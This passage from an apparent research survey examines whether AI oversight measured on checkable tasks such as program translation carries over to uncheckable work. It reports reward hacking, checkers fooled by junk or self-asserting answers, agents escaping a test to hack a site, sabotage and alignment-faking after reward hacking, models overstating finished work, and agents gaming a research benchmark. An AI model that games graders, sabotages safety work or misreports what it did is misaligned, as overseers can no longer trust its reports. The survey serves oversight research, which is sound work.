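A developer can also use verdicts to train the overseer. The critic or judge assesses many outputs, earns a reward when its assessment agrees with the verdict, and later assesses work that has no verdict. Its skill may not carry over to that work. The training also has a separate weakness, which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had to correct in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

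A team at the Chinese company DeepSeek wanted a model to write rigorous proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which no proof assistant can check directly. Rewarding correct final answers would not help, since many proofs have no numerical answer to check. The team trained a verifier on proofs that human experts had marked 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier had to list a proof's problems and then give a mark. If the expert's mark was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

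This reward depends only on the mark, so a verifier could give a flawed proof the right mark while inventing the flaws. To prevent this, experts scored some of the verifier's critiques, and the researchers used these scores to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the problems in a critique are real and justify the mark. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier itself. The verifier's marks stayed as accurate as before.

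The verifier's marks then served as the reward for training a model to write proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and 24% of its reward depended on how honestly and accurately it did this. Admitting a flaw therefore earned more reward than claiming that a flawed proof was correct. When given a lot of computation at test time, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to experts who marked its best-scoring proofs.

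As the proofs got harder to mark, the team automated the marking too. The verifier assessed each new proof many times, and the team used further assessments to check any flaws it reported. A proof got the low mark its critiques gave it if enough of them held up, and counted as correct if none found a real flaw. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But a proof whose flaw the verifier misses every time will enter the training data as correct, and the next verifier will learn to miss that flaw too.

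For translated programs, an automatic check could replace the meta-verifier. It would run both programs on the input a critic names and reward the critic only if the outputs differ. In related work, Fang and colleagues trained their model to predict Alive2's error messages for its own code. The model got so much better at avoiding errors that it eventually no longer needed to write out the corrections. Anyone who trains a critic this way needs to test it on different programs, because the verdicts used in training are no longer withheld from it.

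### What a faulty checker teaches

A mechanical checker can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of mistake on mathematics problems. It first tested rule-based checkers, which use handwritten rules to compare a model's answer with a stored one. When these checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected an average of 14% of right answers, often because the model had written the answer in a different form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". This share was higher for stronger models and harder problems.

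Those rejections slow learning. When the researchers used a small language model to recheck the answers the rules had rejected, the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%.

Training the small checking model on labelled examples made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but it did worse as a source of reward. After about 450 rounds, the reward rose sharply while the share of right answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The checker often accepted a single bracket or a long run of meaningless text as a correct answer, and the model in training had learned to produce these.

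Huang and colleagues went on to test many checkers with wrong answers designed to fool them. The table shows how often each checker accepted three kinds:

| Checker | Text asserting that the answer is correct | Empty symbols | Meaningless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training as a checker | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| The same model after training | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a large general model | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
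| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, its mathematical version | 4.5% | 18.9% | 5.1% |
| xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without reasoning first | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All of these checkers were given the correct answer, which an overseer of uncheckable work doesn't have, and only had to compare the model's answer with it.

The untrained checker in the first row accepted many of these answers, but no model exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models they trained were not capable enough to find the weakness. xVerify was robust in training as well as in the test. Huang and colleagues suggest that a checker that reasons in writing has more opportunities to be misled by an answer.

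GRPO gives some wrong acceptances an especially large effect on training. Suppose a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers at random, and the model cannot yet solve a certain problem. In about one group in 13, the checker will accept at least one of the eight wrong answers. If it accepts exactly one, that answer's advantage is +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. Everything the model learns from such a problem comes from the checker's mistakes. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over many problems, but a real checker tends to repeat the same mistake, which the model can learn to cause.

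### Whether the gains are real

Even with a sound checker, it can be hard to tell how much a model has improved. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the method works but argues that many published gains are overstated. One reason is that researchers sometimes give the trained model more attempts than the original. A model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight, with no further training. Another reason is that the training data may have included the benchmark questions. When Tu, Wu and colleagues reran published models under standard conditions, some scores on a competition mathematics test differed from the published ones by six to eight percentage points, though part of this came from differences in how the developers had calculated their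 scores.

They also found that trained models decline to answer far less often. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek's V3 model left 480 unanswered, while R1, which DeepSeek made from V3 largely by reinforcement learning, left 81. On questions that both attempted, R1 was more accurate (34.6% against 27.5%) and its confidence was better calibrated, but it did only modestly well on the extra questions it attempted. When a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". If models guess instead of declining, an overseer would face a larger number of wrong answers stated with confidence.

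Like reinforcement learning, training a model to imitate a reasoning model's answers can reduce the number of questions it leaves unanswered. A 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unanswered before any training in reasoning and 76 after this imitation training. A version trained with reinforcement learning left 63 unanswered. Accuracy on shared questions stayed at about 17% throughout.

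A model might also do well in training by memorising its questions. Zhu and colleagues derived a mathematical guarantee against this, based on the idea that a model cannot have memorised many answers if a very small file can store everything that training changed in it. The guaranteed accuracy on new questions is the accuracy in training minus a penalty, which grows with the size of the file and shrinks with the number of questions. In four fields, including programming, the guaranteed accuracy was well above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11% of what the trained model achieved. The guarantee covers new questions of the same kind. Extending it to another kind of task requires marked examples of that task, which people cannot produce for work they cannot check.

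### Models that pass without doing the task

A capable model working as an agent, with access to files and tools, may raise its reward by interfering with the scoring or searching for the answers, as well as by writing a misleading answer. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

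Models now vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA reports rates from the same test of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest rate.

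Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

How often a model cheats also depends on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents running on six leading models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. A model that rarely cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios may cheat more under different instructions.

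Asking models whether they tried to cheat is not a reliable way to find out. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked models about their conduct in its tests, they did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute also concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is.

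### When cheating spreads to other conduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether learning to cheat on coding tasks changes how a model behaves elsewhere. They started with a model that had no safety training and taught it about ways to cheat on coding tests, through either instructions or documents written for the purpose. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where these cheats would work.

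The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also got worse on tests of other kinds of misconduct, which the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

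After ordinary safety training, which used RLHF on chat-style requests, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought it was safe.

Three remedies worked: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied so that it covered more than chat, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which is called *inoculation prompting*. This one-line change to the model's instructions cut the other misconduct by 75–90%, even though the model cheated more than 99% of the time. According to the researchers, the model otherwise learns to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general, and permission to cheat breaks that association.

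Inoculation does not make the reward accurate, so the model may still fail to learn the task. In a related experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, with instructions that asked for the cheating. The model did not learn to cheat without those instructions.

MacDiarmid and colleagues used specially written documents, which makes their main result harder to interpret. Hu, Wright and colleagues had found in preliminary work (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*) that documents discussing a model's tendency to cheat can make it cheat more or less, even if they contain no examples of cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model may therefore have picked up some attitudes from the documents. But misconduct also spread when they used instructions instead, so the documents cannot be the whole cause. In August 2026, according to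 InternetUA, further Anthropic research again found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

Cheating can carry over even without training. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents started a new problem with no record of anyone else's work. Of those that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

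These results complicate the use of translation as a safe testbed. A wrong translation in an experiment harms nobody, but if the checker has a loophole and the model learns to exploit it, training could make the model less trustworthy on work unrelated to code. Experimenters can reduce the risk by denying the model access to the checker and by looking for outputs that pass for the wrong reasons. They can also test how the model behaves on unrelated agent tasks before and after training.

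A high score on translation would not rule out every such change. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts its grader will reward. A sound equivalence check rewards exactly what the developers want, so a reward-seeking model and an honest one would both produce correct translations. They might behave differently only on work where the reward-seeking model predicts that it can fool the grader.

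## Measured transfer from checkable to uncheckable tasks

*Transfer* is the degree to which a result measured on one kind of task holds on another. Suppose reviewers who use a critic catch 80% of faulty translations, and a developer wants to know how many faulty research plans they would catch. Nobody can measure this transfer directly, because no checker can determine which research plans are faulty.

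Researchers therefore pick a second task that they can score, keep its answers out of training, and treat it as a stand-in for work that nobody can check. The second task may be harder than the first, cover a different subject, or be open-ended conversation, which they score by asking a person or a model which reply is better. None of these is a perfect substitute, because harder problems and new subjects still have right answers that somebody has worked out, and the reply that a judge prefers may be wrong.

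Most of these experiments test whether a model trained on one task still solves problems or judges answers well on another. The results are only indirect evidence about whether a person who reviews translations well would also review plans well.

### Harder tasks

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether models could answer hard questions after learning only from easy ones. In one test, the easy questions came from high school and the hard ones from college. Sometimes the models learned only by reading a few worked examples before the question. The researchers measured the results with a version of performance gap recovered. Its floor was the model's accuracy on hard questions with no examples, and its ceiling was the accuracy after learning from hard questions.

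Across four sets of questions on science, mathematics and general knowledge, easy questions usually recovered between 0.7 and 1.0 of the gap. They could work better than hard questions because people label easy questions more accurately. On some specialised physics problems, people who have or are studying for a PhD get up to 40% wrong. The benefit of easy questions may start to shrink once the difference in difficulty is large enough. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question.

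Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, studied models that judge solutions, which makes their experiment closer to oversight. They trained a reward model on solutions to competition mathematics problems from difficulty levels 1 to 3, then used it to score solutions to problems from all five levels. For levels 4 and 5, the models saw only the questions during training.

The reward model remained useful on the harder problems. When it helped choose among 1,024 attempts by a model with 34 billion parameters, the chosen answers were right 52.5% of the time, compared with 46.0% for a plain majority vote among 256 attempts. It also worked as a source of reward for reinforcement learning. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way reached 34.0% accuracy, although people had supervised only the easy problems. The best model of that size trained to imitate solutions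 from all five levels reached 31.4%. Nearly half of the test problems were at the easy levels, but Sun and colleagues report a marked improvement on the hard ones in particular.

These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to train an overseer on short programs and use it on long ones. They are less relevant to research plans, because only the difficulty changed. The answers were of the same kind at every level, and somebody knew them all. Sun and colleagues compare their hard problems to the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Machines could check a proof of that hypothesis within a day, so a task can be extremely hard and still be checkable.

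### Different tasks

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, compare this kind of experiment to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. Nobody should rely on a method that fails such a test. They trained reward models to pick which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them on a different kind of instruction. They built 69 such shifts from one kind of data to another.

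In some tests, the training tasks simply differed a lot from the test tasks. After training on Python programming tasks, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on easy visual puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones.

Other shifts tested for particular mistakes. One instruction was to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, with an added note that an answer in capitals would earn $100. For instructions like this, reward models trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions often scored the disobedient answer higher. They also favoured common human misconceptions, and they favoured the right answer even when an instruction explicitly asked for a wrong one.

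Clymer and colleagues then picked 15 varied shifts that standard training handled badly and tried seven training methods on them. The best method looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that separated good responses from bad ones. It scored close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. The shifts were chosen for their difficulty, so this fraction is not an estimate of how often transfer fails in general.

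The 84% and the failures are compatible because a reward model can choose correct answers without having learned to recognise correctness. It may instead have learned to recognise text that resembles what people usually write on the internet. In most data, correct answers also read like normal ones, so a model that had learned to recognise either would score highly on US history. The two kinds of model would give different results on the $100 question, where a person might well take the money but the instruction forbids it.

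Some of the measurements support this explanation. Text that a language model predicts well has low *perplexity*, which is calculated with the same formula as the measure of surprise in Gorbett and Jana's experiment. On the test examples, the LLaMA-30B reward model chose the lower-perplexity response 70% of the time and the correct response only 66% of the time. Clymer and colleagues doubt that it had simply learned to use perplexity as a cue. If it had, it should have wrongly chosen low-perplexity responses more often after training on data where the cue worked well, but that pattern was weak. They suggest that models may instead give more weight to qualities that were common in the text they were first trained on, though their evidence for this is also weak.

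An experimenter who tests transfer only on ordinary examples could therefore be badly misled. They can avoid this by including examples where judging by the intended quality gives a different answer from judging by its likely substitutes. For translated programs, these could be tidy translations with a fault and clumsy translations without one. A machine can check whether each translation is equivalent to the original program, whereas on an uncheckable task nobody could confirm that the examples were labelled correctly.

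Larger models transferred better across the large shifts, but on average no better across the shifts that tested for particular mistakes. Results from smaller models predicted those from LLaMA-30B quite well. Across all 69 shifts, the results of a model with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.90 with LLaMA-30B's. Experiments on small models may therefore reveal many of the failures a larger model would have, although the models tested differed in size by only about a factor of ten.

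Clymer and colleagues warn that a reward model with a good average score could still be open to reward hacking in training. Models can also do well on their tasks by imitating human judgement, so a method that worked on those tasks might still fail on superhuman work.

### Conversation scored by preference

Open-ended conversation usually has no stored answer to compare a reply with. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on verified mathematics improves conversation, and vice versa.

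Earlier comparisons usually changed both the questions and the reward, so they could not separate their effects. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were mathematics problems, questions from mixed subjects (mostly science and engineering), or requests from ordinary conversations. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer with a stored one, or from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and was never given a stored answer.

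MATH500 is a set of math problems, and HumanEval is a set of programming tasks. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a language model judge prefers the trained model's reply to a reference model's. All scores are percentages.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
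| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half conversation, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on verified mathematics and training on conversation gave almost the same score on MATH500, 79.8% and 79.2%, a difference of three problems out of 500. Training on verified mathematics scored slightly higher on harder competition problems, at 14.3% against 11.7%. The improvement on MATH500 was not just in formatting. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare even before training.

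Training on verified mathematics raised the score on AlpacaEval, a conversation benchmark, from 4.3% to 29.9%, while training on conversation raised it to 61.2%. Mathematics training therefore produced 45% of the gain from conversation training. On Arena-Hard it produced 71%, so the measured amount of transfer depends considerably on the test.

Training on more verified questions did not close the gap. Yin, Fu and colleagues compared their models with General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from mixed subjects. General-Reasoner-4B scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval. With only the reward changed, the reward model added just 4.4 points on mathematics prompts but 12.7 points on mixed subjects, probably because answers to mixed-subject questions can differ more in ways other than correctness.

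The order of training mattered too. After a model trained on conversation was trained on verified mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%. Training on mathematics first and then on conversation gave the best MATH500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run, 83.2%, but an AlpacaEval score of only 48.8%.

The main pattern also appeared in a model twice the size, which scored 82.4% on MATH500 and 35.6% on AlpacaEval after training on verified mathematics, and 81.0% and 63.6% after training on conversation. The pattern held with a different judge too, although the scores changed a lot. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the 4-billion-parameter models scored 8.9% after verified mathematics and 21.9% after conversation. Models trained with the reward model wrote longer replies, but conversation training still scored higher on Arena-Hard after adjustment for length and formatting,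 by 77.0% to 62.8%.

A judge may prefer a reply because it is clear, complete or friendly. These qualities matter to users but don't make a reply correct, so preference scores don't measure truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had already found that training could raise people's approval of a model's programs while hardly improving the programs themselves. The comparison also favours conversation training, because a reward model that has learned human preferences rewards much the same qualities that AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure. The 61.2% may partly reflect this similarity.

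The evidence is firmer for transfer in the other direction, from conversation to mathematics. Training on conversation improved the model's results on MATH500, which has right answers. But oversight researchers mostly need to know about transfer from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, and Yin, Fu and colleagues could measure that only by preferences.

The mathematics gains may also have little to do with any particular skill transferring. Every kind of reinforcement learning in the experiment raised the MATH500 score by six to twelve points, and training on just 1,000 conversation prompts brought it to 76.4%. Yu and colleagues similarly trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on questions outside mathematics, using no checker and rewarding reasoning that made the model more likely to produce the reference answer. Its MATH500 score rose from 63.0% to 78.0%. If so many kinds of training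 raise mathematics scores, a higher score is weak evidence about what the model learned from any one of them.

### Methods for learning from a weak teacher

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, kept the task the same and weakened the supervision. To imitate people supervising a more capable AI, they trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The strong model was usually more accurate than its teacher, but less accurate than if it had learned from correct labels. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), attributes this method's main limits to the teacher's errors and to fitting the strong model too closely to them.

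Experiments of this kind usually report performance gap recovered, with the weak teacher's accuracy as the floor and the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels as the ceiling. Hase and colleagues object that this floor can be too low, because a strong model may beat the teacher without any training. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the untrained strong model 75%, the strong model after weak supervision 78%, and the ceiling is 80%. The method recovers 0.9 of the gap if the floor is the teacher's accuracy, but only 0.6 if the floor is the untrained strong model's accuracy.

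In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways for a strong model to learn from a weak teacher. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. The student's main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap, and their work cost about $18,000 in total.

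The agents could submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked. One agent tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test data had in effect become tuning data, so 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on new examples.

A better test was to apply the methods to other tasks. The researchers took two that had worked well on chat preferences and used them to judge whether mathematics answers and programs were correct. Anthropic reports these shares of the gap recovered:

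| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat preferences | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best on chat preferences | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method carried over to both tasks, and even on code its result was about twice that of the best method people had tuned. The second method left the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. A developer could have measured that accuracy in advance on a checkable task, but this would be much harder on an uncheckable one.

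The researchers used the same methods on the new tasks but allowed themselves to adjust settings such as the learning rate. If they chose those settings using scores on the new tasks, they relied on information that nobody would have on uncheckable work. That would make the transfer look somewhat better than a developer could expect in practice.

The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system on another set of preferences between chatbot replies. The method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it in the summary as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it was one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap. The method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, combines this with the strong model's own predictions, and trains on the resulting labels. On the production data, Sonnet's predictions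 about which reply was better were too weak to correct many labels.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out Sonnet's knowledge because they had it choose A or B without reasoning first. One trial of one method can't show whether the approach works at that scale. But the task was again predicting preferences, so even using the same kind of task did not guarantee transfer from small models to a large one.

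### When a checkable task is too easy to check

Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran the search on chat preferences because, on mathematics and code, the agents kept finding ways to get the labels without solving the supervision problem. On code, the agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and saw which ones worked, without using the weak teacher or the strong student. They also found patterns in the data that gave away many answers, and sometimes recovered labels through the scoring system. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The researchers disqualified the results they caught, so the figures above exclude those results.

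A serious problem for checkable testbeds is that a method that depends on running the program might recover the whole gap on code but be useless for overseeing a research plan. Experimenters who forbid the overseer to run translated programs therefore need to apply the same rule to any agent that develops the oversight method.

Testing on harder problems of the same kind did not expose all the tricks, because some of the patterns the agents had exploited in the mathematics and coding data also held in the harder problems. Methods that used those patterns so appeared to transfer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend searching on several kinds of task and then testing on entirely new datasets.

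A follow-up study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, supports the advice about variety. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misconduct, including deception and flattery. For each kind, they tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, scored by a geometric mean so that a method that failed on any one benchmark got no credit. The leading method for each kind also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and those gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the results did not generalise.

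The agents in this follow-up never saw the test examples, and a separate program scored the trained models. But all the benchmarks, including the unseen one, measured failures that researchers already know how to recognise. By analogy, an oversight method that works on translation, mathematical proofs and circuit designs deserves more trust than one that works only on translation, but the three tasks could still share a feature that research plans lack.

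### A critic that keeps learning from verdicts

At least one developer already relies on this kind of transfer in training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a large open model, in 2025. According to Kimi's announcement, the model judges its own work on tasks with no mechanical check, such as writing a research report. It compares pairs of its outputs against written criteria, and its judgements supply the reward.

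A critic like this could become less reliable as the model learns to get high scores from it. Moonshot therefore keeps updating the critic during training, using outputs from tasks that a machine can check. The company expects the critic's judgement on open-ended work to improve as it learns from the results of these checks. Shao and colleagues' verifier also supplied rewards for work without a mechanical check, but it learned to mark proofs from experts' marks on other proofs. K2's critic has to apply what it learns from mathematics and code to creative writing and advice.

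Moonshot's evidence that this works comes from the finished model. In the company's own tests on Chinese requests, judges preferred K2's answer to ChatGPT-4o's 65.4% of the time and preferred ChatGPT-4o's 17.0% of the time. In July 2025, K2 also ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a public leaderboard where people choose between two anonymous replies. These preference scores reflect everything that went into the model. Moonshot does not report a comparison with a critic that had never learned from verdicts, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the updates contributed.

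The written criteria penalise hedging and reward a single clear answer, so Moonshot warns that K2 may overstate its certainty on questions that call for caution. Verdicts on mathematics might not correct this, because a correct answer to a mathematics problem is not penalised for confidence.

The next model, described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), uses model-based graders much more widely, including for coding and search agents. These graders supplement the mechanical checks by scoring qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and appearance. Moonshot uses several sets of criteria so that the model cannot gain by exploiting just one. The reported results are again for the finished model.

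A controlled test would be fairly simple to design. Moonshot could train two copies of the model in the same way, except that only one copy's critic would learn from verdicts on mathematics. Both critics would then judge translated programs without seeing the verdicts. If the critic that learned from mathematics accepted fewer wrong translations than the other without rejecting more right ones, its judgement would have carried over to a task it had not learned from.

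## Whether results on checkable tasks should be expected to carry over

All the transfer studies ended on a task that somebody could score. The last step, to work that nobody can score, has to rest on argument. To conclude that reviewers who accept 20% of faulty translations would also accept about 20% of faulty research plans, we have to assume five things:

1. The verdicts on the translations were right.
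2. The reviewers in the experiment were as limited as the real ones will be.
3. Faulty plans contain the same kinds of error as faulty translations.
4. The model behaves the same whether or not anyone can check its work.
5. The model's training puts equal pressure on the reviewers in both settings.

None of these is exactly true, so the question is how far off each one is and whether the error makes oversight look better or worse than it is.

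### What the verdict covers

A check that misses subtle faults can make an overseer look more reliable than they are. Experimenters can reduce this risk by using a stronger check, such as a solver or a proof, or by auditing a random sample of verdicts. For translation, these options make the accuracy of the check the easiest of the five assumptions to meet.

An equivalent translation of a program can still copy a security hole from the original, and a reviewer who rejects the translation for that reason gets marked wrong. The experimenter can make the scoring fair by telling reviewers to judge only equivalence, but the test then leaves out whether they notice that the goal itself is mistaken, which is a large part of reviewing a research plan.

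### The overseer's limits

Experiments usually give the overseer one output at a time and a reasonable period to judge it, but contractors who spent 50 minutes on a program in an experiment might have only five at work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece is beyond an expert's understanding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer for code from automated accounts.

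Even without a perfect match, experimenters can vary the overseer's time, knowledge and ability, plot the false acceptance rate against each, and extend the curves to the conditions they expect. Engels and colleagues did something similar for gaps in ability between models. Their fitted curves have two plateaus, where gains in general ability don't change the result, so a trend measured in one range may not continue into the next.

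A curve of this kind would be little help with an argument that no human can follow. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that a method for aligning a superhuman AI might depend on concepts people do not have, in which case more time would not help a reviewer. But a translated program, however long, consists of steps that a programmer can follow one at a time.

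### Kinds of error

A single input can prove a translation wrong, but often no single observation would prove that a research plan's experiment measures the wrong thing or that its conclusion is too confident. AI agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim) and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

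Many mistakes that overseers make have little to do with the subject. In both law and medicine, people looked for confirmation of the model's answer, and model judges favoured long arguments in mathematics. A method that corrects these habits on translations may well correct them on other tasks.

Experiments on debate are the most difficult case for this reply. Irving, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, describes them in an interview with 80,000 Hours. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a false argument so complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one would ask where. Barnes had found and fixed several earlier weaknesses in the rules, but this one remained. Researchers call this problem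 *obfuscated arguments*, and Irving says it still has no good solution.

In a debate about a translation, the honest debater can get around this problem by naming an input on which the programs differ. Debate may therefore work better on translations than on research whose conclusion rests on a long chain of reasoning.

### Behaviour when nobody can check

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, skipped parts of it and then claimed to have finished. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check with a program. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small project that involved reproducing a published result, it often left out substantial parts without mentioning this. If asked directly whether it had followed the full instructions, it usually admitted at once that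 it had not. Greenblatt suspects that training had rewarded it for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious.

Models acting as reviewers often missed cheating. Runs in which the model cheated got less done but looked better, and some write-ups convinced a reviewer that had been told to look for that kind of cheating. If models do this more on uncheckable work, a false acceptance rate measured on translations could underestimate the rate on that work.

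This is one researcher's experience with models that developers have since replaced. In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on similar tasks, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work. Experimenters can also recreate the incentive by rewarding the model only for the overseer's approval, so that cutting corners is rewarded as much on translations as it would be on plans.

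A capable model can tell that it is writing a program and may guess that somebody will run it. A model that cuts corners only when it expects not to be caught might translate code carefully but write careless research plans. To rule this out, experimenters would have to convince the model that nobody will run its code.

### Pressure on the overseer

In Irving's example, a model trained to play the board game Go against an opponent of fixed, limited strength learns moves that work only on weak players, and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, an amateur player, has noticed the same tendency after playing too many weak opponents. An overseer who supplies the reward is in the position of the weak opponent. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that training on human approval removes only the errors reviewers notice.

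Experimenters can reproduce much of this pressure. They can train a model against the overseer while withholding the verdicts, as Kenton and colleagues did, and can reward it for finding the overseer's mistakes. Pressure that builds up over many models is harder to reproduce, and an experiment that trains one model for a few weeks leaves it out. Greenblatt points out that companies choose between training processes according to how the resulting models behave in use. If the companies can't tell good work from work that only looks good, each choice may favour models that are better at looking good.

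Most of these differences would make oversight look better on translations than it would be on plans. Some would make it look worse, since real reviewers of research are usually specialists and most participants in the experiments were not.

### A bound from learning theory

Learning theorists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which someone learns to sort items of one kind and then has to sort items of another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the standard result. They call the kind with labels the source and the other the target. Here the source is translations, the target is research plans, and a *rule* is any way of deciding which outputs to accept. Given a set of possible rules, every rule in it satisfies:

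target error ≤ source error + D + λ

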